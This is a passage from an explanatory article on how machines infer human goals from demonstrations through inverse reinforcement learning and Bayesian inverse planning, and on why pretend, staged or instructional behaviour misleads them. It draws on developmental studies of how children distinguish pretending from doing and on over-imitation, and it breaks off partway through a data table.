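# Recognizing performed, pretend or staged behavior when inferring goals from human demonstrations

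## Why can watching people act mislead a machine about what they want?

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do this all the time. When they see a woman hurrying toward a bus stop, they conclude that she wants to catch the bus. Engineers have tried to give machines the same ability, partly because showing a machine how to do a task, such as loading a dishwasher, is often easier than writing down what counts as doing it well.

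Inferring goals from behavior requires some assumption about how the two are linked. The usual assumption is that people act to bring about the ordinary result of their actions, so someone who folds towels wants folded towels. This is right most of the time, which is why the method works. But people also play with children, teach, rehearse, appear in films and lie, and their movements can then look much the same even though their goals differ. A home robot that mistakes a pretend sip for a real one may only fetch an unwanted glass of water. The mistake matters more when a machine builds a lasting picture of someone's preferences from many such moments.

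### From actions to goals

Researchers call a recorded or observed stretch of behavior a demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations. This function assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the person wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains observed behavior. It is called "inverse" because the ordinary problem is to find the best behavior for a given reward function. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes the ordinary problem in its standard form, a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. From these, a planning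 algorithm can work out the best thing to do. For each action *a* in each state *s*, it computes a value, Q\*(*s*, *a*), which is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on.

Cognitive scientists use nearly the same computation, under the name inverse planning, as a model of how people read one another. The observer considers several possible goals and asks which of them would have made the observed action likely. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

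P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before the action. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be for a person who had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the observer's belief after seeing the action.

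The prior can come from experience, or the observer can simply treat all goals as equally likely. The likelihood takes more thought, because it requires a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is Boltzmann rationality, which borrows a formula from physics:

P(*a* | *s*, reward) = exp(Q\*(*s*, *a*)/λ) ÷ Σ exp(Q\*(*s*, *a′*)/λ)

The sum runs over all the actions *a′* that the person could have taken. Better actions are exponentially more likely. If one action is worth two points more than another, the person picks it about 7.4 times as often when λ = 1, about 55 times as often when λ = 0.5, and about 2.7 times as often when λ = 2. As λ shrinks toward zero, the person's chance of making a mistake also approaches zero, and as λ grows very large, the person's choices become random. To find the probability of a whole sequence of actions, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual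 steps. Because IRL allows for mistakes in this way, one wrong turn on the way to the kitchen does not convince the learner that the person wanted to go somewhere else.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a small world, taken from Ullman and colleagues (2009), in which an observer's inference can be followed move by move. A robot and a piece of cheese move around a kitchen floor that has one pink tile and one green tile. The cheese wants to sit on one of the tiles. The robot may want a tile too, or neither, and its attitude to the cheese has five possible settings, from very helpful to very hostile. The observer starts by treating all 30 combinations of goals and attitudes as equally likely, and updates after each move.

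In one run the robot really was helpful, and both characters followed their best plans. The inverse planner correctly inferred that the cheese's goal was pink and the robot's was green. It left open whether the robot was helping, which was reasonable because the cheese had already reached its tile, and a helper with nothing left to do behaves just like a bystander who does not care. This run shows the method at its best, but the planner could only consider the 30 combinations that someone had written down beforehand.

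### A sip from an opaque cup

A home robot sees a person raise an opaque cup and tip it toward their mouth. Before the motion, the robot's estimate that this person wants a drink is 0.3. If they do want one, the motion has probability 0.6. If they do not, it has probability 0.02. The figures are invented, but nothing about them is odd. Bayes' rule gives

P(wants a drink | motion) = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.194 ≈ 0.93

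So the robot should be about 93% confident that the person wants a drink. If its job is to help, it might fetch the water jug.

Now suppose that the person is a father at his daughter's toy tea party, and that the cup is empty. The arithmetic is still correct, but the figure of 0.02 is a problem. Boltzmann rationality treats raising a cup without wanting a drink as a poor choice, perhaps a lapse of attention, and therefore rare. For the father, though, raising the cup is the right choice because he is playing along, and he will do it again as soon as someone pours him more pretend tea. The calculation accounts for people who want a drink and people who make mistakes, but not for people who are pretending.

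Watching for longer makes the error worse. Each sip multiplies the odds in favor of thirst by 30, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.02. If the robot multiplies these fixed probabilities for every sip, it treats each one as separate evidence, and after three sips it is more than 99.99% confident in thirst, which is the wrong explanation.

A designer could raise the 0.02 to account for people who lift cups for other reasons. At 0.1 the posterior falls to 0.72, a more cautious estimate, but it falls for everyone, including someone who really is thirsty after a run. The robot also still can't use signs of pretending, such as a giggle or an exaggerated slurp, because the model doesn't connect them with play.

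The problem is misspecification, a mismatch between how a learner assumes people behave and how they do behave. Bayes' rule isn't at fault, since it works with whatever hypotheses it is given. The mismatch can also arise outside games. Ho and colleagues point out that IRL typically assumes that experts are only doing a task, when they may be intentionally showing someone how to do it. Their example is a cook preparing raw chicken. Alone, the cook works as efficiently as hygiene allows. In front of a complete beginner, the same cook might wash their hands with extra care, and make sure the beginner sees it, to teach that raw meat must not touch the other food. A learner that assumed the cook was only making dinner could conclude that the cook especially likes washing their hands.

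### Six modes

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson ran into the same difficulty in January 1952, when he went to the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco to look for ways to tell whether animals recognize their signals as signals. He saw two young monkeys play-fighting. Their moves resembled combat, but it was clear to him, and he thought to the monkeys too, that they were not fighting. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) concluded that the monkeys must also be exchanging the message "this is play". He wrote that the playful nip stands for the bite, but "does not denote what would be denoted by the bite".

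He went on to separate three types of message. The first is mood-signs, which are outward parts of the mood itself and which an animal gives off without meaning to. The second is imitations of mood-signs, which occur in play, threat and histrionics. The third is messages that let the receiver tell the imitations from the originals. Standard IRL treats every human action as a mood-sign. Bateson was theorizing from a zoo visit and psychiatric work, not reporting an experiment, but his account describes well what the robot at the tea party is missing.

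People also mistake performed acts for real ones. Bateson reports that in the Andaman Islands, two sides make peace after each has been given ceremonial freedom to strike the other. There is always a danger that someone will mistake a ritual blow for a real one and turn the peacemaking into a battle. He described a milder case in a 1955 talk. When Big Sister, a character in a radio soap opera, caught a cold, some listeners would send the station a bottle of aspirin. They were trying to help, and they made the same mistake as the robot with the water jug.

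The sociologist Erving Goffman built his book *Frame Analysis* (1974) on Bateson's idea. A frame, in his sense, is people's understanding of what is going on in a situation. Goffman distinguished two ways of transforming an activity that already has a meaning. In a keying, such as a stage play or a puppet show, the participants pattern what they do on a familiar activity but see it as something quite different. In a fabrication, some people arrange matters so that others will form a false belief about what is going on. Davis's review of the book, in Davis and Gamson's *Review Symposium* (1975), explains that everyone involved in a keying is aware of the transformation, whereas somebody involved in a fabrication is not. Fabrications can be benign, like practical jokes and psychology experiments, or exploitative, like con games.

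Davis also mentions a keying that fails, in which a passer-by mistakes a film crew at work for robbers holding up a bank. The crew has deceived nobody, but the passer-by was not part of the arrangement. A robot in a living room, or an algorithm fed with video, is very often in the same position. The father at the tea party is open with his daughter about pretending, but he may not have considered that a machine in the room was also drawing conclusions from what he did.

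Behavior can be ambiguous about its motive or about what kind of act it is. Persson (2019), in *Framing Social Interaction*, quotes Goffman on the diner who cleans off his plate and whom others might see as "starved, polite, gluttonous, or frugal". All four are motives for really eating, so a good inverse planner with the right list of goals could weigh them against one another. Persson also quotes a passage about a person who sends a message. The sender may mean it, or may be practicing, joking, sending a falsehood for the other side, or writing with a gun at his back. Here the doubt is about the kind of act, or its "mode", which a list of motives for the genuine act would not cover.

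We can mostly tell the modes apart by asking whether the actor wants the ordinary result of the act and, if not, whether the observer is meant to notice.

| Mode | Does the actor want the ordinary result? | Is the observer meant to notice if not? | With the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Yes | Does not arise | Drinks because of thirst |
| Trying and failing | Yes, but it does not come | Does not arise | Tips the cup and finds it empty |
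| Showing | Perhaps, but the lesson comes first | Yes | Lifts the cup slowly so that a toddler sees how to hold it |
| Pretending | No | Yes, if anyone is there | Sips "tea" at a toy tea party |
| Performing | Perhaps, but the audience's impression comes first | Yes in a theater, often not in a staged video | Drinks with visible relish in an advertisement |
| Deceiving | No, or only as cover | No | Fakes a sip so that the host thinks the wine is going down |

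Doing and trying have the same answers in the table and differ only in outcome, so a robot that confuses them will still be right about the goal. Showing, pretending and performing are more alike than they look in the table, and differ in what the observer is meant to get from them. Showing is meant to teach the goal or the method, and performing is meant to leave an impression. Pretending isn't meant to give an observer anything in particular, and it is the only one of the three that doesn't need an observer, since a child can hold a tea party alone.

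Chandra and colleagues describe acting mathematically as choosing actions for the inferences that an inverse planner will draw from them. They imagine a baby between a piece of candy and a cupcake. Moving south is a sensible step toward the candy, but a baby that wants the cupcake might also do it. An actor playing a baby that wants the cupcake might instead go west, because that rules out the candy for the viewer. West would be a poor route for a baby with no audience. An observer that takes the actions literally becomes more confident as the performer gets better.

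Performing and deceiving overlap. If a family acts out a quarrel for a video and lets viewers believe a hidden camera caught it, they are both performing and deceiving, so it would be artificial to insist on one label.

### Cases that strain the definitions

When a fire alarm goes off, two hundred office workers walk down the stairs and stand in the parking lot. If someone announced a fire drill the day before, the workers have keyed an evacuation. They move as people do in a fire, but they know there isn't one and they mislead nobody. This counts as pretending under the definitions used here, although few people at a fire drill feel playful and "rehearsing" would be the natural word. If nobody announced the drill, the workers are doing, not pretending, because they want to get out of a building they believe is on fire. An inverse planner that infers they are escaping a burning building is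 right about their goal but wrong that there is a fire. Only the safety officer who set off the alarm is in a different mode, deceiving the workers with a benign fabrication. The two evacuations could look identical on film, since they differ only in whether the workers were told about the drill beforehand.

An actor who really drinks on stage poses another problem, because the drinking has its ordinary result and the water is gone. We can still work out his purpose by asking what would make him stop. A thirsty man who finds his glass empty goes to the tap, while the actor lifts the empty glass and pretends to drink because the scene requires it. He is performing even on a night when he happens to be thirsty. A robot that has only one clip of someone drinking from a full glass cannot apply this test. It would also need to see what the person does with an empty glass, or know that he is on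 a stage.

A company might also pay a worker to fold towels on camera so that it can train a robot on the recordings. Between takes, someone shakes the towels out and the worker folds them again. The worker wants the wage and doesn't need the towels to stay folded, or it would be frustrating to see them shaken out. The worker is showing if they fold in a way meant to make the method clear, and performing if the set is meant to pass for an ordinary laundry day.

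How the learner will use the inference matters more here than the label. "The goal is a neat stack of towels" correctly describes the task the company paid for, but not what the worker desires. A robot that only has to fold towels can therefore take the recording at face value, while one trying to find out what this person likes cannot. Likewise, a machine can learn about kitchen hygiene from the exaggerated hand-washing of the cook with the chicken, but the hand-washing is poor evidence of how that cook spends an evening alone.

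The hardest case comes from developmental psychology. Lillard's *The Development of Play* describes an older child who gets a younger one to play maids so that the two of them really clean the house. The older child uses the game to get a clean house, while the younger one may not care about the dust. Yet both are pretending, since both act as if they were maids and know that they are not. They are pretending to be maids, but they are really sweeping. A mode such as pretense applies to an act under a particular description, so the same behavior can have several modes. Deterding's *The Game Frame* (2009) makes a similar point about Goffman's frames, which people can nest or layer, so the theory allows for play that is also work.

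Lillard uses the maids to show that play can't be defined by its visible form. Students of animal behavior had proposed that play stops short of the real thing: the dogs do not injure each other, and the cat does not eat the ball. But the maids finish the job. Her other example is a child who puts a spoon to a toy duck's mouth. The child may be pretending to feed the duck or demonstrating where spoons go, and the difference lies in the child's mind. She concludes that the behavior alone is sometimes not enough to tell which it is.

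People can use some cues to recognize play. Lillard reports a study in which Smith and Vollstedt showed 70 adults film of children playing and doing other things. Half of the adults sorted the scenes into play and not-play, and the other half rated them on five features. Three features best predicted which scenes counted as play: the behavior was nonliteral, the children seemed to enjoy it, and it was flexible in form. The first two are of limited help to a machine. A robot can't use nonliteral behavior as a cue, because whether an act is nonliteral is what it has to find out. Enjoyment is visible but unreliable, because children who play at scary monsters may not look happy, and people also smile over real drinks.

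Still, the spoon and the duck are probably harder cases than most a robot would encounter, because people who pretend in front of others tend to show that they are pretending. In *The evolutionary significance of pretend play* (Ma and Lillard, 2017), adults watched film of women eating, or pretending to eat, from covered bowls, a setup similar to the opaque cup. The adults easily identified the pretenders from their behavior alone.

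## How do children tell pretending from doing?

Lillard and Witherington (2004) studied mothers having real and pretend snacks with their toddlers, and found that the mothers seldom said when they were pretending. The child has to work it out from how the mother behaves. Children have to start doing this young, since Kavanaugh and colleagues (1983) observed parents pretending in front of seven-month-olds. A baby who took every such display literally would form mistaken beliefs about everyday things like telephones and tea.

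### The signs of a pretend snack

According to Ma and Lillard, a mother who only pretends to eat moves faster than when she eats real food, makes sound effects, smiles in an exaggerated way and varies her pitch more. She also tends to look the child in the eye, do the pretend act and then smile, as if to say that the act was silly. The more mothers did these things, the more their toddlers smiled and pretended too, which suggests that the toddlers understood the eating was pretend.

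Later work in Japan found similar changes in mothers. The 18-month-olds whose mothers gave more signs were better at understanding another person's pretending six months later. Perhaps toddlers learn the signs from their parents. But mothers who give more signs may also play more, and the extra play could explain the correlation.

Pretend snacking is faster than real snacking, but mothers also hold their hands at their mouths for longer when they pretend to eat, according to *What Makes an Act a Pretense One?* (Ma and Lillard, 2013). The paper distinguishes such behavioral signs from deviant content, its term for the absence of something the real act needs or produces, such as food in the bowl or ink from the pen. Observers can quickly recognize pretense when they can see that something is missing, but they can't see whether an opaque cup is empty.

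The signs of pretending also appear in other behavior. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes two scenes with Koko, a gorilla who lived with human caregivers. At about four years old, she slurped from a doll's plastic cup, put the cup to the doll's mouth and then held it out for her caregiver to drink from. At about 38, she tilted an empty mug to her lips and made much the same slurping sound, apparently because she wanted her caregiver to fill it. The robot with the water jug would have been right to fill the older Koko's mug. Slurping from an empty cup shows that the act isn't ordinary drinking, but an observer needs the rest of the scene to tell whether it is a game or a request.

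Joking is another behavior similar to pretending, since a parent who jokes also does something wrong on purpose and expects the child to notice. Hoicka and Butcher found in *Parents Produce Explicit Cues which Help Toddlers Distinguish Joking and Pretending* that parents give different cues for joking and pretending, and that toddlers use these cues to guide their own actions.

Richert and Lillard (2004) tested how well people can tell pretending from doing by behavior alone. They showed adults and children aged 3 to 10 short clips of mothers having real or pretend snacks, with a small black rectangle covering where the food would be. In one of their experiments, adults sorted 80% of the clips correctly and preschoolers 57% (guessing would give 50%). Children caught up with adults by about age seven.

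In 2013, Ma and Lillard used refined versions of these clips, removed the sounds of real food, and asked viewers to explain their answers. The 55 college students were right 88% of the time, and the 44 children, who were about five, were right 61% of the time. The children called 74% of the pretend snacks pretend, but they also called 54% of the real snacks pretend, so the 74% alone overstates how well they could tell the two apart.

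One possible reason was that five-year-olds think everything on a screen is pretend. To test this, Ma and Lillard ran a second study with 39 new children and added clips that showed the food or the empty containers. Children correctly identified 94% of the real clips and 86% of the pretend ones, so they knew that people on television can really eat. On clips that hid the contents, they again did well with pretending (83%) but no better than chance with real eating (53%).

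The explanations suggest a different reason. When adults correctly called an act pretend, about 58% of the main reasons they gave were about movement and 19% about missing food or drink. For the children in the first study, 17% were about movement and 48% about missing content. "There's no real food" would be a sensible reason, but nobody could see whether there was any. Ma and Lillard suspect that five-year-olds identify pretending by missing content, and guess whether it is missing when they can't see. The explanations are limited evidence, since adults also cited content they could not have seen, and people often don't know what led them to a judgment. But the children's scores on real snacks fit the idea that they were guessing about content.

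### The covered bowls

In *Where is the real cheese?*, Ma and Lillard (2006) showed children the covered-bowl films that adults had found easy. In each film, one woman ate and another pretended to, and both held their hands so that no food was visible. The experimenter then brought out the two bowls and asked the child where the real food was. Children aged 30 months chose the right bowl more often than chance. Two-year-olds did not, although they smacked their lips and reached more in response to the real eating. The two-year-olds seemed to notice a difference that they couldn't yet use to answer the question.

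To do the task, the child has to see which woman is pretending and then reason that a pretender is less likely to have real food. In their 2017 experiments, Ma and Lillard made the reasoning easier by showing the child what was in the two bowls before covering them out of the child's sight. The child knew that one bowl held, say, raisins and the other did not, but not which woman had which. In each film, which lasted about a minute, two women sat side by side reading magazines, and each in turn put hers down and ate, or pretended to eat, for about 30 seconds. The pretender made sounds, moved in an animated way and smiled broadly, while the other woman ate quietly. A parent then asked the question, and the child pointed.

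Ninety-six children took part, 32 in each of three experiments, half of them about 24 months old and half about 30 months. Each child had four trials, and guessing would give 50%.

| What the bowls held | What the parent asked for | Correct at 24 months | Correct at 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in one, nothing in the other | The real food | 67% | 70% |
| Food in one, small toys in the other | The toys | 66% | 81% |
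| Food in one, nothing in the other | The empty bowl | 59% | 61% |

Both ages beat chance in the first two experiments, and neither did in the third. Ma and Lillard ran the experiment with toys because a child who finds the real food may only have recognized real eating as real. To find the toys, they argue, the child has to recognize the pretending as pretending and infer that the pretender is using toys in place of food. But a toddler might reach the same answer more simply, by matching the noisy, smiling woman with the toys because toys go with fun, without thinking about what the toys stand for.

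The failure with the empty bowl is odd because only the question had changed from the first experiment, and a child who knows where the raisins are could find the empty bowl by elimination. Ma and Lillard suggest that two-year-olds struggle because imaginary food has no physical object to represent it, as a toy would. The question may also have been the problem, since it asked toddlers to point to "nothing" when one of the bowls held a snack. The drop may not even be real, since eight or nine percentage points is a small difference between groups of 16 children, and Ma and Lillard allow that the ability may be emerging at this age.

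The actresses also produced the signs on purpose, using a list drawn from the earlier studies of mothers. The experiments therefore show that toddlers can use these signs when a stranger gives them, but not how often strangers give them while pretending.

### A pen that will not write

A toddler could pick out the pretender by sorting the women into silly and plain, without knowing the pretender's goal. Rakoczy, Tomasello and Striano (2004), in *Young Children Know That Trying Is Not Pretending*, used two acts that look alike but have different goals. An adult moved a capped pen over paper for about 15 seconds and left no mark. When he was trying to write, he looked at the pen with surprise and frustration and made a puzzled "Hmm?" When he was pretending, he looked amused and made sounds as if admiring his drawing. He then handed the pen to the child. There was a pencil lead under the cap,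 so the child could write with it.

An inverse planner that did not consider pretending would infer from both acts that the man wants to write on the paper and is doing it badly. That inference would be right only when he was trying to write.

In the first study, 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds each saw an experimenter perform eight acts, trying in four and pretending in four. The acts also included pouring, drinking and eating. He had told the children they were playing an imitation game. After he tried, the three-year-olds mostly did the act properly or made a real attempt. After he pretended, they mostly pretended too and didn't care that the pen left no mark.

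The two-year-olds also did the real action after he tried to do it. After he pretended, however, they tried to do it for real as often as they pretended. They still pretended more often after he pretended than after he tried, so they had noticed some difference. Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that a pen that can be made to write may be too tempting. In informal pilot tests with an ordinary pen, even three-year-olds hardly ever just pretended. In a follow-up, *Two-year-olds grasp the intentional structure of pretense acts*, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2006) add that the children may have recognized the pretense but mistaken it for a lesson in the real action, as when a football trainer pretends to kick a ball to teach a technique.

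Two simpler explanations could account for the three-year-olds' success. Before each block of four acts, the experimenter had warmed the children up with acts of the same kind and rewarded them for copying. This might have put them in the habit of pretending or trying, an effect psychologists call priming. The children might also have been mimicking him. A child who waves a capped pen and hums appears to be pretending, whether or not the child understood that the experimenter was pretending.

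The second study, with 24 new three-year-olds, dealt with priming by mixing the two kinds of act in the warm-up. The experimenter also announced each act, for instance by saying he was going to eat something now, so that children knew which action he had in mind. The person scoring the responses did not know which version the children had seen. The overall result held, although children who saw the trying block first showed only a weak tendency to answer pretending with pretending. Children could still have ignored the announcements and mimicked the movements.

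In the third study, Rakoczy and colleagues no longer counted copying, only responses that went beyond what the adult had done. A child who was only mimicking would have had no reason to give such responses. Eighteen three-year-olds had a teddy bear, a bowl with a toy fork and a toy wrench within reach, and had practiced with all of them. If the adult had pretended to pour, a child might pretend to drink from the cup or give the teddy a drink. If he had tried to pour and failed, a child might use the wrench to open the container, or say that they had to open it first.

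The children extended each kind of act appropriately more often than inappropriately. The evidence was strong for trying but weaker for pretending, where the result was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in just the predicted direction.

In a 2006 follow-up, Rakoczy and Tomasello repeated the third study with younger children. The 18 who were about 27 months old responded appropriately to both pretending and trying, this time with strong evidence for pretending. The 30 who were about 22 months old were less consistent. Out of two chances each, they extended the pretense about 0.8 times on average after the adult pretended and 0.3 times after he tried. They responded to the difference, but even after the adult pretended, they extended the pretense less than half the time. The follow-up successfully replicated the earlier finding, though two of the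 same researchers ran it with the same materials.

A child could still respond correctly in some cases by following a rule of thumb, such as joining in when an adult laughs and helping when an adult frowns. Rakoczy and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that children notice the different expressions without grasping the different intentions, and reply that the responses were too systematic for that. I think their reply works best for pouring, where a child could infer from a laugh that it's time to play, but not that the cup is now "full" and that somebody should drink from it.

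Whether the cup is "full" in a pretend game depends on the players, since the cup itself has not changed. In *On tools and toys* (Rakoczy, Tomasello and Striano, 2005), an adult showed children of 18 and 24 months unfamiliar objects and either used them as tools or pretended with them. He might strike a glass with a plastic tube to make a sound, or pretend that a paint mixer was his toothbrush. Children copied both kinds of act, but they copied pretend acts less than tool use and also invented fewer of them. The 24-month-olds also looked at the adult more when they were pretending than when they were using a tool.

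Rakoczy and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A child alone could discover that a tube can strike a glass, because that depends on what the tube is made of. But a paint mixer is a toothbrush only because the players treat it as one, so a child new to the game has reason to check with the other player. Looks toward the other player are modest evidence for such a broad idea, and in the first of the three studies, as many children dropped out or were excluded as completed the session. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them* describes a continuing disagreement among researchers about whether pretending starts within the individual child or between people.

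### Moe the troll

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what young children understand when someone pretends. In 1987, Alan Leslie proposed that children have a built-in concept of pretense. Suppose a mother talks into a banana. If her child stored "this is a telephone", that would distort what the child knows about both bananas and telephones, a problem Leslie called representational abuse. He argued that the child instead stores something like "Mother pretends that this is a telephone". The part about the telephone is decoupled, or cut off from what the child believes about the object, so it doesn't distort the child's knowledge. On this view, the abilities to pretend and to understand other people's pretending come from the same mechanism and appear together, at around 18 months.

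Other psychologists think this gives toddlers too much credit. On the "behaving-as-if" account, a young child thinks pretending to be a rabbit means acting in a way that would suit a rabbit, and doesn't realize that anything in the pretender's mind matters. Friedman and Leslie (2007), who oppose this account, say it makes the young child a behaviorist about pretense.

The capped pen is a problem for the behaving-as-if account. A man who tries to write with it and a man who pretends to write with it are both acting as if the pen worked, so a child with only this concept should treat them the same way. Rakoczy and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate account, in which young children understand pretending as a kind of intention. Someone who pretends intends only to act as if they were doing something, while someone who tries intends to really do it. On this account, children can grasp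 the difference without a built-in mechanism and before they understand how pretending differs from holding a false belief.

The best-known evidence on the other side is from Lillard (1993), *Young children's conceptualization of pretense*, which told children about Moe, a troll who hops like a rabbit but knows nothing about rabbits. Adults say Moe is not pretending to be a rabbit, because nobody can pretend to be something they have never heard of. Most four-year-olds and many five-year-olds said he was pretending. Lillard (1998), *Wanting to be it*, changed the story so that Moe was not trying to hop like a rabbit, and most four-year-olds still said he was pretending. This second result is difficult to explain on Rakoczy and colleagues' account as well as Leslie's, because the story is about intention and the children were twice as old as some of those who passed the pen test.

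*Understanding pretense as causal inference* (Sobel, 2023) reviews several related studies with similar results. When a character had fallen in the mud and didn't know that his clothes now had stripes, about 65% of four-year-olds said he was pretending to be a tiger. Preschoolers said only 35% of the time that a person needs a brain to pretend. Some children said that a spinning top that looked like a ballerina was pretending to be one.

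Critics replied that the Moe story is strange. It describes a troll who hops like a rabbit, but it rules out the obvious reason and gives no other. A child might well ignore the part about what Moe wants to make sense of the hopping. When Richert and Lillard (2002) gave Moe a reason to hop, that he was walking on hot pavement and didn't want to burn his feet, children did better.

The wording of such questions can mislead researchers too. Joseph (1998) told three-year-olds about one character who sneezed and another who pretended to sneeze, and asked which one was trying to sneeze. He counted the pretender as the right answer, and 60% of the children gave it. Rakoczy and colleagues object that the right answer is neither, since part of pretending to sneeze is not trying to sneeze.

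Sobel explains the errors by distinguishing two kinds of cause. The intention to pretend to be a rabbit produces hopping, so hopping is evidence of the intention. Knowing about rabbits doesn't produce the intention, but the intention can't arise without that knowledge. Sobel calls the knowledge an enabling condition, and argues that preschoolers understand causes that produce things better than conditions that merely allow them. A child who overlooks whether someone knows about rabbits judges by the hopping alone, and concludes that the person is pretending to be one.

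The same idea can be expressed with Bayes' rule, although Sobel does not present it as a formal model. If Moe has never heard of rabbits, the prior probability that he means to imitate one is zero, and it stays zero however much he hops. The four-year-old acts like an observer who gets the likelihood roughly right but ignores what Moe knows when setting the prior.

Sobel (2009) tested the account using batteries, an enabling condition that preschoolers already know about. Four-year-olds heard that Moe's land had rabbits but no kangaroos. One battery had a picture of a rabbit and another had a picture of a kangaroo, and only the rabbit battery went into Moe's backpack. Moe then hopped in a way that suited both animals. When asked whether he was pretending to be a kangaroo, children correctly said no about 70% of the time, compared with 35% when the pictures were on wooden dowels of the same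 size.

That is a large improvement for such a small change. Children may be able to understand the role of knowledge once they have a familiar example of something that has to be in place first. But they may instead have been answering a question about batteries, since a child who thinks a troll without a kangaroo battery can't do kangaroo things will say no without considering what Moe knows.

Sobel (2006) had also varied how much an action reveals about a character. Four-year-olds heard a story about Zoltron, a character from another planet, and then saw Moe, who had never heard of Zoltron, do one of Zoltron's ordinary actions. Children more often denied that Moe was pretending to be Zoltron when Zoltron's other actions were fantastic than when they were ordinary. Sobel's explanation is that an ordinary action is a poor clue to a character who mostly does impossible things, just as walking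 around is a poor way to play Superman.

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers ask children different questions. Sobel cites Lillard's point in *Pretend Play as Twin Earth* (2001) that in studies where young children do well, researchers tend to tell them that someone is pretending and then ask what that person is thinking. In the Moe studies, researchers describe what is in the character's mind and ask whether he is pretending. Children may be able to infer what a pretender is thinking before they can use someone's thoughts to judge whether he is pretending.

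Evidence from babies has not settled the question either. Onishi and colleagues (2007) showed 15-month-olds an actor who pretended to pour water into one of two cups. The babies looked longer when she pretended to drink from the other cup, as if they had kept track of which one was "full". Tee and Dissanayake (2011) reproduced the result, but found that babies also looked longer when the actor did the same thing with real water. The babies may have been reacting to actions that didn't fit together, without understanding that any of them were pretend.

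The pen studies matter more for goal inference than the troll task, because they show that many children of two or three respond to what a pretender is trying to do, years before they can say what pretending requires. Rakoczy and Tomasello leave open why this gap is so long. A machine could plausibly have the opposite problem and be able to define pretending well but not recognize it.

### What children keep from a game

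The father at the toy tea party isn't thirsty, but his performance still correctly shows that people pour tea from a pot into a cup and then drink it. A child who believed everything in the game would be confused, but ignoring all of it would mean missing a chance to learn about tea.

In *Do children learn from pretense?*, Hopkins, Dore and Lillard (2015) describe a range of possibilities, from everything in a pretend game passing into the child's beliefs to strict quarantine, in which nothing does. Children clearly bring real knowledge into the game, since a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone uses knowledge of real telephones to make it ring. The open question was whether they also take some facts out of the game and leave others behind.

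Sutherland and Friedman (2012, 2013) tested whether preschoolers apply what they learn from pretending to real animals. A puppet called a "nerp" pretended to enjoy a cherry (a red bead) and dislike a carrot (an orange bead). The experimenter then put the puppet away, showed the children a photograph of a loris, an animal few of them knew, and told them it was a nerp. The children did well at identifying what nerps like and dislike when choosing between two foods, but were right about half the time when they had to name the food themselves. Hopkins and colleagues point out that children may have passed the easier test by recognizing foods they had seen with the puppet. The studies also had no comparison group that learned the same facts outside a game.

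In a study by Hopkins and colleagues, an experimenter showed 56 children of about five that a screwdriver turns screws and can also bang a drum. Some children then heard, "Let's pretend that this screwdriver is a sprock." The others heard that the screwdriver really was also a sprock. Both groups watched the experimenter use it to push a ball out of a tube and heard that this is what sprocks do. After an unrelated task, a second experimenter, who didn't know which version each child had heard, tested them in another room so that the children wouldn't think the game was still going on. The children also went through the same steps with a spoon called a "coodle".

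The second experimenter gave the children a new object, said it was another sprock or coodle, and asked what it was for. Children from the pretend group chose the new function 60% of the time. Those from the other group chose it 24% of the time, and more often chose the ordinary function of a screwdriver or spoon. With three functions to choose from, guessing would give 33%. The pretend group still remembered that it was a game, since they correctly recalled the pretense on 98% of trials.

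The children also had to find a sprock among six objects. Those who had heard that the screwdriver really was a sprock picked a familiar match, such as another screwdriver, on 76% of trials, compared with 31% for the pretend group. The pretend group more often picked an unfamiliar object of a similar shape, such as a long, thin milk frother (26% against 10%). They seem to have reasoned that if a screwdriver makes a good pretend sprock, a real sprock probably looks something like a screwdriver.

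However, pushing a ball out of a tube takes something long and thin, so children could have guessed the shape from the function. In a second study, with 54 children, the experimenter said only who owned the sprock. The pretend group again chose the unfamiliar object of similar shape more often than the others did (40% to 13%). But they chose the familiar match even more often, on 48% of trials, so many of them either did not make the inference or did not trust it.

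These children accepted some parts of the game and not others. Many rejected the claim that a screwdriver is a sprock, kept the claim about what sprocks do, and drew a conclusion about shape that nobody had stated. This reasoning worked partly because the experimenter was cooperative and chose props that made sense. If she had used a teapot for the sprock as a joke, the same reasoning would have led the children to a wrong conclusion.

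Children also sometimes carry over things they know to be false from pretense into their real behavior. Harris and colleagues (1991) asked young children to pretend there was a monster in an empty box and then left them alone with it. These children were less likely to go near the box than children who had pretended it held a rabbit, even though they knew it was empty.

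## Why do children copy the useless parts of a demonstration?

The children who heard about sprocks kept some parts of the game and dropped others, but children are often less selective about real demonstrations. If an adult taps the lid of a box twice before opening it, many children will tap the lid too, even when they can see that tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. This behavior is a problem for goal inference because a machine watching such a child would normally infer that the child thinks tapping helps or likes tapping.

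### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used two boxes of the same design, one clear and one opaque. Each had a hole in the top covered by a bolt and a hole in the front covered by a door. A demonstrator removed the bolt and pushed a rod into the top hole, then opened the door and used the rod to pull a reward out of the front hole. The first two actions were irrelevant because a barrier inside the box kept the rod from reaching the reward through the top. The barrier was visible in the clear box but not in the opaque one.

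Horner and Whiten tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four, giving each participant three turns with each box. The figures are the median shares of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Who, and which box came first | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear first | 8% | 0% |
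| Children, opaque first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear first | 80% | 75% |

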